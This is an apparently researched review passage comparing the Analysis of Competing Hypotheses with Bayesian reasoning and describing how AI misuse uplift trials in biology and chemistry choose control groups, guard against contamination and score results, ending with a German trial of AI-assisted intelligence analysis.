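| Group A has never attacked a railway | 0 | −1 |
| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−2** | **−1** |

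ACH favours group A, for which there is no positive evidence. The four items pointing to group B don't affect the score, and adding more items like them wouldn't either.

Bayes' rule, by contrast, uses evidence in both directions. With several clues it is easiest to apply to odds. For each independent clue, an analyst multiplies her odds by how likely the clue would be if B were guilty, divided by how likely it would be if A were:

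$$\frac{P(B \mid E)}{P(A \mid E)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(A)} \times \frac{P(E \mid B)}{P(E \mid A)}$$

Say that she starts with even odds. Each of the first four items is three times as likely if group B is guilty, the ceasefire is one-fifth as likely, and group A's lack of interest in railways is twice as likely. The odds on group B become

$$1 \times 3^4 \times \tfrac{1}{5} \times 2 = 32.4$$

or about 97%.

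Heuer's rule draws partly on the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that evidence can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) suggest in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* that the rule may misapply this argument. Popper was writing about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes. But a ceasefire announcement doesn't refute the claim that group B bombed the bridge, because militants sometimes lie or disobey their leaders.

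Mandel and colleagues also point out that the score depends on when an analyst thinks −2 is justified. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count weakly against one hypothesis and that three items count more strongly against a second. All three give the first hypothesis −5. One analyst uses −2 readily, gives the second hypothesis −6 and favours the first. Another uses −2 for only two of the three items, gives the second hypothesis −5 and declares a tie. The third saves −2 for extreme cases, gives the second hypothesis −3 and favours it.

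### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether ACH makes working analysts more accurate. They recruited 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, with an average age of 28 and 14 months' experience on average, and randomly assigned half to use ACH. That half took the organisation's half-day ACH course before the test and had to follow ACH's eight steps. The other half took the course afterwards and could use any method.

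The analysts had to judge which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. The Acanda made up 5% of the region's population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. For each tribe, the analysts saw how common 12 attributes were, such as being under 40 or speaking a certain language. They also knew which six attributes the man had and which six he lacked, and could assume all this information was accurate.

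To find the correct answer, one first works out how likely a member of each tribe would be to match the man on all 12 counts. Among the Conda, 90% are under 40, as he is, and 25% use social media, as he does. For an attribute he lacks, one uses the share of the tribe without it. If the attributes are independent within each tribe, the 12 shares multiply:

$$0.9 \times 0.25 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.25 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 \times 0.6 \times 0.6$$

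That comes to about 8.54 in a million. Multiplying by the tribe's share of the population, and then dividing by the total for all four tribes, gives the probabilities:

| Tribe | Share of population | Matches per million members | Share × matches | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 9.27 | 0.46 | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 4.12 | 0.82 | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 8.54 | 2.56 | 46% |
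| Dengo | 45% | 3.80 | 1.71 | 31% |

An analyst needs both the attributes and the population shares. If she weighed all 12 attributes perfectly but ignored the shares, she would name the Acanda, the smallest tribe. She would name the Dengo if she looked only at the shares.

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examines the same 50 analysts' written work to see how they reached their answers. The table combines the two sets of results. "Average error" is the mean gap between an analyst's four probabilities and the correct ones.

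| | With ACH | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, percentage points | 26 | 21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Named the Conda as most likely | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Ranked two or more tribes as equally likely | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |

(The smaller totals in the control column leave out analysts whose written conclusions were incomplete.)

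Both groups did badly. Answering with random numbers between 0% and 100% would have produced an average error of 33 points, and picking one of the four tribes at random would have been right a quarter of the time. The ACH group was slightly less accurate, but the difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 2-point advantage for ACH to an 11-point disadvantage. The experiment doesn't show that ACH reduces accuracy, but it makes a large benefit on this task unlikely.

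ACH did help with one step, rating which attributes were informative. The ratings of analysts who used it had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the control group. Yet within the ACH group, analysts who rated the attributes well were hardly more accurate about the tribes than those who rated them poorly. Mandel and colleagues hadn't expected this, and suggest that ACH has analysts compare the hypotheses on one item at a time, then gives them a crude rule for combining the items.

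An example using the study's data shows how coarse the scale is. An analyst might give an attribute −2 if only 10% of a tribe would match the man on it, −1 if 25% would, and zero if 40% or more would. All four tribes would then score exactly −7. Real analysts made their own ratings, but the coarse scale helps to explain why so many of them reported ties.

Few of the 25 used ACH as Heuer designed it. Only five judged the tribes on contrary evidence alone, while 19 also counted supporting evidence, as most of the control group did. The control analysts' instructions were to consider all the hypotheses, identify the most diagnostic information and explain why they rejected the alternatives. Twenty of them reorganised the data on paper, and 14 of those drew a matrix with the same layout as ACH's. The trial thus compared analysts who had just learned ACH with analysts who had already received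 some of its advice, so it may understate how much ACH helps someone who would otherwise write down the first answer that came to mind.

### Repairing and pooling the answers

Mandel and colleagues then tried to improve the answers they had collected from the analysts. Their first operation, *coherentization*, treats each set of probabilities as a point in space and replaces it with the nearest set that obeys the rules of probability. For example, if an analyst gives the four tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 120%, coherentization subtracts 5 percentage points from each, leaving 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. Dividing each number by the total is simpler, and on these data it would have worked slightly better.

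The second operation is to average the repaired answers across analysts. Suppose that three analysts have these probabilities, the first being the set just repaired:

| | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo | Average error, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 15% | 25% | 35% | 25% | 8.5 |
| Analyst 2 | 5% | 15% | 60% | 20% | 7 |
| Analyst 3 | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% | 10.5 |
| Average of the three | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% | 3.5 |

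The average is more accurate than any single analyst's estimate because one analyst's overestimates offset another's underestimates. It also gives the right tribe, although analyst 3 didn't.

In the experiment, coherentization reduced the average error by 35%, from 23 points to 15. Averaging all 50 coherentized answers reduced it to 9, 61% below the original. Small groups achieved most of the gain from averaging, and beyond three analysts, no step up in group size brought a statistically significant improvement. Giving more weight to analysts whose original answers were more coherent didn't help.

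The 61% looks less impressive beside two answers that require no analysis. Giving every tribe 25% would have produced an error of about 13 points, smaller than the typical analyst's error even after the repair. Copying the population shares from the question and ignoring everything else would have produced an error of about 10 points, nearly as small as that of the pool of 50 professionals.

Much of the improvement came from removing extreme answers, which needs no insight. Mandel and colleagues acknowledged this after they ran the same operations on random numbers and found that averaging reduced the error by a comparable amount. Averages of random answers move towards 25% for each tribe, which isn't far from the truth here. But averaging also made the analysts' ranking of the tribes steadily more accurate as the group grew, and it didn't improve the ranking in random answers. The individual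 analysts had some knowledge of which tribes were likelier, and averaging made that knowledge easier to detect.

Coherentization could also distort the results of uplift trials. If participants enter a separate probability for each hypothesis, an AI system could greatly reduce their error just by making their numbers total 100%, without improving their understanding of the evidence. Researchers may then credit the AI with an improvement that a spreadsheet could have made. They can prevent this by having both arms use a form that accepts only answers totalling 100%.

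### Other tests of ACH

The tribe problem is tidier than real analysis because it includes exact percentages, which analysts rarely get, and a truth serum, which they never get. Karvetski and Mandel therefore tested ACH with vaguer evidence on 227 Canadian graduates who weren't analysts. Each participant judged six cases in which a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was a background check, worded as "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants with official-style ratings for reliability and credibility.

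These cases have no correct answers, so Karvetski and Mandel tested whether people were consistent with their own beliefs. Participants first put a number on each phrase and rating. Suppose someone takes "likely" to mean 75%, trusts a poorly rated informant 55% of the time and trusts a highly rated one 95% of the time. The background check and the weak informant point to a street artist, and the strong informant to a gang member. The odds on a street artist should be

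$$\frac{0.75}{0.25} \times \frac{0.55}{0.45} \times \frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 0.19$$

or about 16%, which leaves 84% for a gang member.

ACH brought people no closer to the answers implied by their own numbers. Both groups were much too cautious. By Bayes' rule, their answers should have been an average of 33 percentage points from even odds, but they were only 13 points away after Karvetski and Mandel adjusted them to total 100%. This resembles the underconfidence in the Canadian government's forecasts, though these participants had no managers to fear. They also saw each case twice, with the roles of gang member and street artist swapped. Their answers to matching cases differed by 22 points with ACH and 18 without, a gap of borderline statistical significance. This counts against the expectation of ACH's supporters that it makes reasoning more consistent, but the participants learned it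 from a short online introduction, and a trained analyst might apply it more steadily.

Earlier and smaller experiments looked mainly at confirmation bias. Lehner and colleagues (2008) divided 24 people among four conditions. ACH reduced the bias in people without analytic experience but not in those with it, partly because the experienced group was less biased to begin with. As Dhami and colleagues note, some of the control group already knew ACH and may have used it. With about six people per condition, neither result is reliable. A larger test by Maegherman and colleagues (2020), with 191 law students, found no such benefit. Students trained in ACH and students who had only read about cognitive bias were both more likely to ask questions that could clear a suspect than ones that could incriminate him. Only about a third of the trained students reported using the ACH matrix.

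The layout of the ACH matrix may itself hinder analysts. The 161 people at the British university saw their evidence as an ACH matrix, as the same matrix turned on its side so that each hypothesis had a row, or as plain text. Most people took account of contrary evidence when the hypotheses were in rows, but most of those given the ACH layout or plain text picked the answer that ignores it. Reading along a row may make it easier to consider everything about one hypothesis before moving on to the next. However, the cases had only two hypotheses, and nobody has shown that the sideways matrix makes analysts more accurate.

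Stromer-Galley and colleagues (2021) tested a web application that borrows parts of ACH without requiring the whole procedure. It drops the two features of ACH that critics object to most, the matrix and the rule against counting supporting evidence when ranking hypotheses. Its results are therefore evidence about a different technique and can't show that ACH works.

By 2024, researchers had tested Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) as a whole in about six experiments. Together, the experiments showed little or no benefit to judgment and some signs of harm. Particular steps may still be useful, such as rating how informative each item of evidence is.

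### The case for structured techniques

Some evidence supports ACH. In January 2000 Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, compared it with less formal approaches and found that it had a significant advantage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006). Coulthart reviewed 12 structured techniques in 2017 and concluded that ACH was effective and had a "highly credible evidence base". Mandel and colleagues consider this conclusion unwarranted. Most of the earlier studies were small, several had no proper control group, and hardly any measured whether analysts' probability estimates were accurate. They add that Lehner's team found no benefit for the analysts in their study.

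Supporters of ACH can fairly object that the later experiments left out the problems it was meant to solve. The American government's handbook recommends it for large amounts of data, but the analysts in the tribe experiment had 12 facts on a page. They also knew all four hypotheses from the start, so ACH couldn't help them think of one they had missed. The population shares were very unequal, which, as Dhami and colleagues acknowledge, put ACH at a disadvantage because it ignores them. Mandel and colleagues answer that they see no reason why ACH should work on messy problems if it fails on a simple one. That is a reasonable expectation, but they haven't tested it. A checklist that doesn't help with 12 facts might still help with 1,200, when the main danger is forgetting something.

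Others defend ACH for reasons besides accuracy. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the chapter in which Heuer set out the method, recommends it for controversial issues because it leaves an audit trail showing what analysts considered and how they reached their judgment. A manager can look at the matrix for the bridge case and ask why the ceasefire outweighs the van. But the trail is useful only if analysts base their conclusions on it. Dhami and colleagues found that 9 of the 25 ACH analysts reached final conclusions that didn't match their own revised matrix, and only one applied a consistent scoring rule to all the evidence. In the control group, every conclusion the researchers could check matched the analyst's working.

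Heuer also expected ACH to help teams by showing exactly where colleagues disagree. Convertino and colleagues (2008) gave a shared version of ACH to nine groups of three students and still found confirmation bias in every group, especially those whose members started with similar beliefs. Because every group used ACH, the experiment can't show whether they would have been more biased without it, and Heuer's claim about teams remains largely untested.

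Agencies have alternatives to structured techniques for reducing bias. Mandel's brief lesson in counting cases immediately made trainees' judgments more coherent, and averaging requires no training. These alternatives weaken the argument, which agencies sometimes make in defense of the techniques, that they can't do nothing about bias.

### What this means for a control arm

Researchers can't assume that requiring ACH in the control arm strengthens the human baseline. It may even weaken the baseline slightly, which would make the AI look better. Including ACH still makes sense if the aim is to learn how much AI improves on an agency's current practice and the agency actually uses ACH. In that case, researchers should record whether participants follow the steps, because many analysts in the tribe experiment didn't. They also need to give both arms the same instructions about method. If the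 AI system prompts its users to consider alternatives and the control arm gets no such prompt, the trial will measure the effect of the prompting along with everything else the system does.

Karvetski and Mandel suggest that ACH may hurt the performance of the best analysts most, by drawing their attention from the problem to the procedure, while perhaps helping the weakest. Nobody has tested this. If it is true, the effect of requiring ACH would depend on whom the researchers recruited, and a result from novices wouldn't apply to experts.

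Pooling analysts' estimates is a safer way to strengthen the human baseline. An averaged probability never has a larger error than the average error of the people in the pool, whether researchers measure absolute or squared error. Its error is smaller whenever some members guess too high and others too low on the same question. This mathematical guarantee applies only to the comparison with the average member, so the best member may still beat the pool. Whether to compare against a pool or an individual depends on what the trial is meant to show.

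Karvetski and Mandel describe another experiment, by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in which mock analysts gave probabilities both before and after using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The pooled probabilities from before ACH were more accurate than those from after it, and the difference grew as more people's answers were pooled. Researchers who want a strong pooled baseline should therefore collect each person's probabilities before any such exercise.

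Pooling analysts' answers can't correct an error that nearly all of them make. In the tribe experiment, 22 of the 25 analysts who used ACH ignored the population shares, so averaging their answers couldn't make up for the omission.

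## How misuse trials choose their comparison groups

Researchers who test whether AI could help someone build a weapon can't recruit terrorists, so they recruit stand-ins, usually people with little training in the subject, and give them a safe task that resembles part of the real one. In the standard randomised design, the control group can use only the internet, while the other group can also use an AI system.

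Anthropic, which has run several such trials, argues that researchers should measure AI's usefulness against the most easily accessible alternative, which here is the internet. That baseline suits a lone amateur, who would have used a search engine before chatbots existed, but it is less suitable for a group that could hire a specialist, because AI adds less to the help such a group can already get.

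### The first trials

Two studies from early 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI had 100 experts and students answer questions, and graded the answers for accuracy. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, those with GPT-4 did at most slightly better than those with only the internet, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. RAND had red teams, groups that play the attacker, write plans for a biological attack, and found no significant difference in viability between plans written with and without a language model. RAND's exercise had only 15 teams and used the models of summer 2023, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). With so few teams, RAND could easily have missed a substantial effect. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues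 later ran a much larger trial for Amazon.

### A trial behind a safety decision

In 2025 Anthropic ran a planning trial for its model Claude Opus 4 with groups of 8 to 10 contractors, who had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for obtaining a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recorded a human uplift trial at only one of the seven AI companies it reviewed.

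Gupta and colleagues list scores of 2.53 times the control group's with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Those ratios are hard to interpret without the control group's score, and chance strongly affects scores in groups this small.

The trial helped Anthropic decide whether Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold called AI Safety Level 3. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, explain that the threshold covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic applied the stricter protections as a "precautionary and provisional action" because it could no longer rule the risk out, but it didn't conclude that the model had crossed the threshold.

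Under a rule like that, a company needs evidence that uplift is small before it can relax, so the dangerous errors are those that make uplift look smaller than it is. The measured gap shrinks if members of the control group secretly use AI or if the people given AI don't know how to use it.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested practical skill rather than planning in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They put 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Participants worked alone on five tasks that represented skills a misuser would need. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how.

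The 76 people in the control arm could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific papers. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before the random assignment, so the course couldn't cause a difference between the arms. Participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study protocol. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed the two arms' together, so the staff who measured the results didn't know who had used AI.

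The preregistered main outcome was finishing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI arm's success rate was 0.79 times the control arm's, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters and with AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

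The interval is so wide because very few participants finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of novices in the control arm and 40.4% in the AI arm would succeed. Outside experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. All of these estimates were too high.

The other results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI arm had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was on a task that 68.8% of the AI arm completed, compared with 55.3% of the control arm, and the AI arm also succeeded about six days earlier. When the researchers split the work into 22 steps, the AI arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.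 The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome would have been with more successes.

The researchers counted 25 people as failures because they dropped out or missed too many sessions. This preserves the random assignment. If people who struggle without AI are more likely to quit, leaving out the dropouts would make the control arm look better than it was.

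Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They gave a three-day task to ten employees with no laboratory experience. Three of the five with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Staff helped people who got stuck, and the researchers judged that the task was too easy for the control group, so the pilot could not show much uplift. They advised choosing a task that few or no unaided people can finish.

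The larger trial met that condition, but its main outcome still provided little information because few participants finished the task, even with AI. A hard task is useful only if researchers also score progress through it. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest dividing the work into segments that participants can attempt even after failing an earlier one.

### Novices at a screen

AI made a much larger difference when the work was entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of questions and computer-based problems, with time limits from 1.5 to 13 hours. After statistical adjustment, access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

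Zhang and colleagues describe this as being 4.16 times more accurate, and the review article repeats the phrase. But 4.16 is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. An accuracy of 5% gives odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, which is an accuracy of

$$\frac{0.22}{1+0.22} \approx 18\%$$

Accuracy was about three and a half times as high. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 2.63 to 6.87, which excludes 1, the value that would mean AI made no difference.

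The trial assigned people in two ways. Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds answered the shorter questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47 people, with scientific backgrounds and programming experience, did the long computer tasks, and most did one task in one condition. Alternating lets researchers compare each person's results with and without AI, so differences in talent between people don't affect the comparison. But it also means the results on six of the eight sets come from only ten people, however many questions they answered.

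The researchers also compared the novices with experts who worked without AI. On one set of troubleshooting questions, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, while experts scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on most of the sets, which weakens the evidence that AI can replace expertise. The control arm had the same time limits as the AI arm, so the difference affects only the comparison with experts.

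AI working alone often did better than people using it. The best model alone scored 49% on one question set and 61% on another, while novices with AI scored 25% and 42%. Some novices may have asked poor questions or rejected good answers. On a set of difficult short-answer questions, however, novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. A model's own score can therefore overestimate or underestimate what people will achieve with it.

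The longest task was an exception, and it is particularly relevant to intelligence analysis. The researchers gave every participant the paper that contained the key method. The control arm scored 58% and the AI arm 53%, which was not a meaningful difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that supplying the paper turned a search task into a reading task. This explanation is tentative, because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. If it is right, the effect of AI may depend heavily on whether participants receive the relevant documents or have to find them.

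### Why written and practical results can differ

The two 2026 biology trials used models from the same period, but one found a large effect and the other no clear effect. Part of this difference may be due to chance. At the low end of the confidence interval for the written tasks, AI would have raised accuracy from 5% to about 12%, a factor of 2.4, and the laboratory trial couldn't rule out an effect of that size.

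There are also good reasons to expect a real difference. Some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading, and participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A novice may also fail to notice when a model is wrong. Participants with AI requested materials sooner than those in the control arm, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those in the control arm became more convinced that it would have helped.

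Practical tasks also require several steps in sequence, and failing one can mean failing the whole task. Suppose a job has three independent steps and an unaided novice has a 40% chance of completing each. She finishes the job 6.4% of the time ($0.4^3$). If AI raises each chance to 50%, she finishes 12.5% of the time. That nearly doubles her chance of success, but in a trial with 77 people per arm it means about 10 finishers instead of 5, a difference that could easily be luck. The same improvement would be easier to detect on a test with separate questions, because each question gives every participant another chance to succeed.

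Analysts mostly read and write, so their work resembles the computer-based tasks more than the laboratory ones. This is a reason to expect more uplift than the laboratory trial found. But aggregating information can also depend on a chain of steps, like the four linked reports in the bridge case. A trial that scores only whether participants name the bomber could therefore miss real progress, as the laboratory trial nearly did.

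### Later trials and stricter rules

In the largest of these, a trial for Amazon published in July 2026, Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 non-experts, who wrote plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Participants had to have taken at least one college course relevant to the type of weapon, except for nuclear, which had no minimum. They could not have a degree in the subject. Setting both a minimum and a maximum defines "novice" more precisely than most trials do.

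The researchers divided the participants into three groups:

| Group | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Wrote a plan with a search engine | Revised it with AI |
| Control only | Wrote a plan with a search engine | Did not return |
| AI only | Wrote a plan with AI | Did not return |

Comparing first-day plans shows how much AI helps someone start from nothing. Comparing the crossover group's two plans is meant to show how much AI helps someone improve existing work, but nobody revised a plan without AI, so an improvement could come from the extra day or from practice.

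Before collecting data, the researchers defined "material" uplift. On at least one measure, the improvement had to be statistically significant and cover at least 10% of the scale in both comparisons. Requiring both makes the flawed comparison less of a problem, because a second day of work can't explain a difference between first-day plans. Only the radiological plans met the standard. Amazon then changed the model and its filters, and a follow-up test found that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

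Experts also judged that 19% to 69% of the AI-assisted plans, depending on the type of weapon, contained AI instruction of at least expert quality. Yet three of the four types showed no material uplift. An evaluator who looked only at the AI's output would have been much more alarmed than one who also looked at what people managed without AI.

Two other trials from 2026 used different comparisons. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a virology trial with a control group and more than one model. Average scores ranged from 27% in the control group to 68% for people using Mythos Preview as an agent, which could carry out steps by itself. People using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The trial could therefore measure both how much AI helped and how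 much the new model improved on the earlier one.

Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a 20-person trial that compared the company's new model with Kimi K3, an existing one, and found no significant difference. This is a sensible comparison for a company deciding whether to release another model, because people who intend misuse can already get the existing one. But the trial had no internet-only group, so it did not measure how much either model helps, and 20 participants are too few to show that the two are equally dangerous.

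### How the set-ups compare

These trials all ask whether AI helps people who lack training, but they gave those people very different conditions:

| Trial | Participants | Time | Control arm's tools | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8–10 contractors | Up to 2 days | Basic internet | Outside firm, using a rubric |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 employees new to lab work | About 3 days per attempt | Internet without AI | Laboratory measurement |
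| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | 39 four-hour sessions | Internet, with AI blocked | Blinded laboratory measurement |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | 1.5 to 13 hours per task | Internet, avoiding AI summaries | Correct answers set in advance |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | 1 or 2 days | Search engine | 4 to 6 blinded expert reviews per plan |

A longer time limit can raise or lower the measured uplift. It lets people without AI catch up, but it also lets people with AI learn to use it better. In the computer-based trial, scores with AI kept rising over time on most sets, while scores without it hardly moved, so a shorter trial would have shown less uplift.

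The trials also differed in their incentives. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends fair hourly pay with bonuses for reaching milestones, because real attackers may be highly motivated and persistent. Paskov and colleagues note that a bonus also gives people in the control arm a reason to cheat. The laboratory trial paid a bonus and controlled participants' devices. In the computer-based trial, most people who did the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers. The researchers argued that this gave them little reason to cheat, but it also gave them less reason to persist with a hard question.

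### Keeping AI out of the control arm

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025 about 16 studies, six of them mainly about biology. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to almost 5,000, with a median of 110. Three weren't expected to become public. Anyone in the control group of an AI trial can open a chatbot on their phone. One practitioner compared the studies with drug trials, in which patients in the control group probably can't get the drug elsewhere.

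This kind of *contamination* hides uplift in a predictable way. In the invented bridge exercise, students with AI found 16 facts and students without it found 7, a difference of 9. Suppose a quarter of the control arm secretly uses AI and benefits as much as everyone else. The control arm's average rises to

$$0.75 \times 7 + 0.25 \times 16 = 9.25$$

and the measured uplift falls to 6.75. In general, if a share $c$ of the control arm cheats in this way, the trial measures only $1-c$ of the true effect.

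The laboratory trial had some of the strictest precautions. The researchers supplied participants with laptops and phones, and blocked AI tools on the devices and on the network. They also blocked email and messaging, and let participants read online forums but not post questions. The two arms worked in separate rooms. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the control arm later said they had occasionally used AI to help with the study. Leaving them out of the analysis didn't change any conclusions.

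The practitioners also suggested offering an amnesty after the study, so that people can admit to cheating without losing their pay. Researchers can then exclude those people, but they may be the ones who found the task hardest. If so, excluding them makes the control arm stronger than a random group would be. Reporting the result both with and without them is safer.

Participants can also receive AI help by accident. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that search engines now include AI and that websites contain text written by AI. This warning appears in a preliminary appendix on human trials, while the formal STREAM standard covers automated tests of models. The laboratory trial blocked AI summaries in search results, and the computer-based trial told its control arm to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves them out. Neither method removes articles written with a chatbot. Some developers define the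 control condition as the online resources of 2023, but researchers can only restrict the current internet and describe what they blocked.

Participants in the control arm can also receive AI help without breaking any rule, for example when an officemate in the AI arm mentions a useful idea from a chatbot. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of randomisation to the way people interact. For participants who work closely together, that could mean assigning whole teams to one arm or the other.

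### When the users and the models change

A trial can also underestimate uplift if the people given AI don't use it well. One practitioner at an AI company expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, but thought they might succeed after six months of practice. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the model identify a problem.

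Training reduces this problem, but if only the AI arm is trained, and the examples resemble the test, participants may learn the subject as well as the tool. *STREAM (ChemBio)* therefore suggests training both arms, as the laboratory trial did. The amount of training needed depends on the question. A few hours of training may be enough to measure how ordinary users perform today. A company that wants to know what people could do with its model in two years needs users who are more skilled. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that researchers often confuse these two questions.

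The AI can change during a trial too. In both 2026 biology trials, participants received newer models partway through, which is realistic but means the result reflects a mixture of models. One practitioner found that a model refused more requests after an update and that the earlier version was no longer available. If a trial lasts months, the researchers may not know exactly what they tested unless the developer agrees to keep a fixed version available.

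If each developer compares its new model only with the previous one, the baseline rises over time and the trials miss the cumulative gain. Suppose that students find 7 facts about the bridge without AI, 10 with this year's model, 13 with next year's and 16 with the one after that. Every trial would show a gain of 3, and none would show that students with the last model find more than twice as many facts as they did without AI. A practitioner called this a "boiling frog" problem, and trials like Reflection's are vulnerable to it. Keeping a group without AI avoids the problem, but that group becomes less realistic each year as fewer people work without AI.

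### What carries over to analysis

Researchers who study intelligence analysis can copy many of these precautions. They can supply the devices, train both arms, register the main outcome in advance and keep graders from knowing which participants used AI. Scoring separate steps is easy if the researchers planted the facts. The Amazon trial's distinction between starting and revising is useful because analysts often update an earlier assessment. A trial of analysis would need a fourth group that revises its work without AI.

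Recruitment should be more realistic than in misuse trials, since researchers can ask real analysts to take part but can't ask terrorists. It may still be expensive. One practitioner who studied legal work used law students because practising lawyers cost too much, and researchers studying analysis could be tempted to use cheaper substitutes too.

An internet-only control arm suits a trial that models a stalker or a small armed group, but it would exaggerate what a new AI system adds to an intelligence agency's work. The fair control arm for an agency is trained analysts using their current tools, including any older AI.

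A company testing for misuse should worry most about a control arm that is too strong, because it could make a dangerous model look safe. For an agency deciding whether to buy an AI system, the greater risk is a control arm that is too weak, which could make a useless product look valuable.

Scoring is also harder, because two good analysts can write different reports from the same evidence, whereas a laboratory sample either met the standard or didn't. The trials of attack plans are a closer model. In the Amazon trial, two technical and two operational experts reviewed each plan, and another expert joined them when their scores were far apart. However, hiding who used AI may not work as well for written reports. In the computer-based trial, answers from the AI arm were about 38 words longer on average and contained more step-by-step lists, so an experienced grader might guess which answers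 came from that arm.

Nobody will carry out the attack plans in weapons trials, so researchers have to rely on experts' estimates of whether the plans would work. Researchers can eventually check analysts' forecasts against real outcomes, but by then the developer may have replaced the model that the participants used.

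## What AI assistance has done for document and data analysis

Very few randomised trials like those on weapons planning have tested AI help with intelligence analysis. The most fully reported is a German study, *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025), which gave 29 soldiers half an hour to answer questions about 50 news articles and let about half of them use an AI tool.

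### Fifty articles in half an hour

The topic was the sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun on April 4, 2017, which killed at least 86 people. According to American, British, French and German accounts, the Syrian air force dropped the gas. Syria, Russia and Iran say that Syrian aircraft hit a rebel gas store with conventional bombs. About a third of the 50 articles were directly useful, a third mentioned the attack in passing, and a third had nothing to do with it. All of them contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", so searching for those words couldn't separate the useful articles from the rest.

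The participants were students on a master's course in intelligence, aged 20 to 33. Fourteen of them, chosen at random, used deepCOM, a tool built mainly on a language model. They could type a question and get an answer with its sources, read shortened versions of the articles, and see names, places and dates highlighted. The 15 in the control group used the same screen with those functions turned off, and had a keyword search and the first words of each paragraph.

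According to Nitzl and colleagues, military analysts usually have only keyword search, because their documents must stay in a secure environment. Keyword search is therefore a fair baseline for an army considering buying the tool. It would be too weak for a trial with amateurs, who can type whole questions into an internet search engine.

Participants had 25 minutes to answer 21 questions in their own words, citing at least one article for each. They then had five minutes to rate how likely various statements were and how confident they felt. Seven experienced military analysts did the same exercise with keyword search and no time limit. Their answers became the answer key, so the scores measure agreement with experts, who can be wrong.

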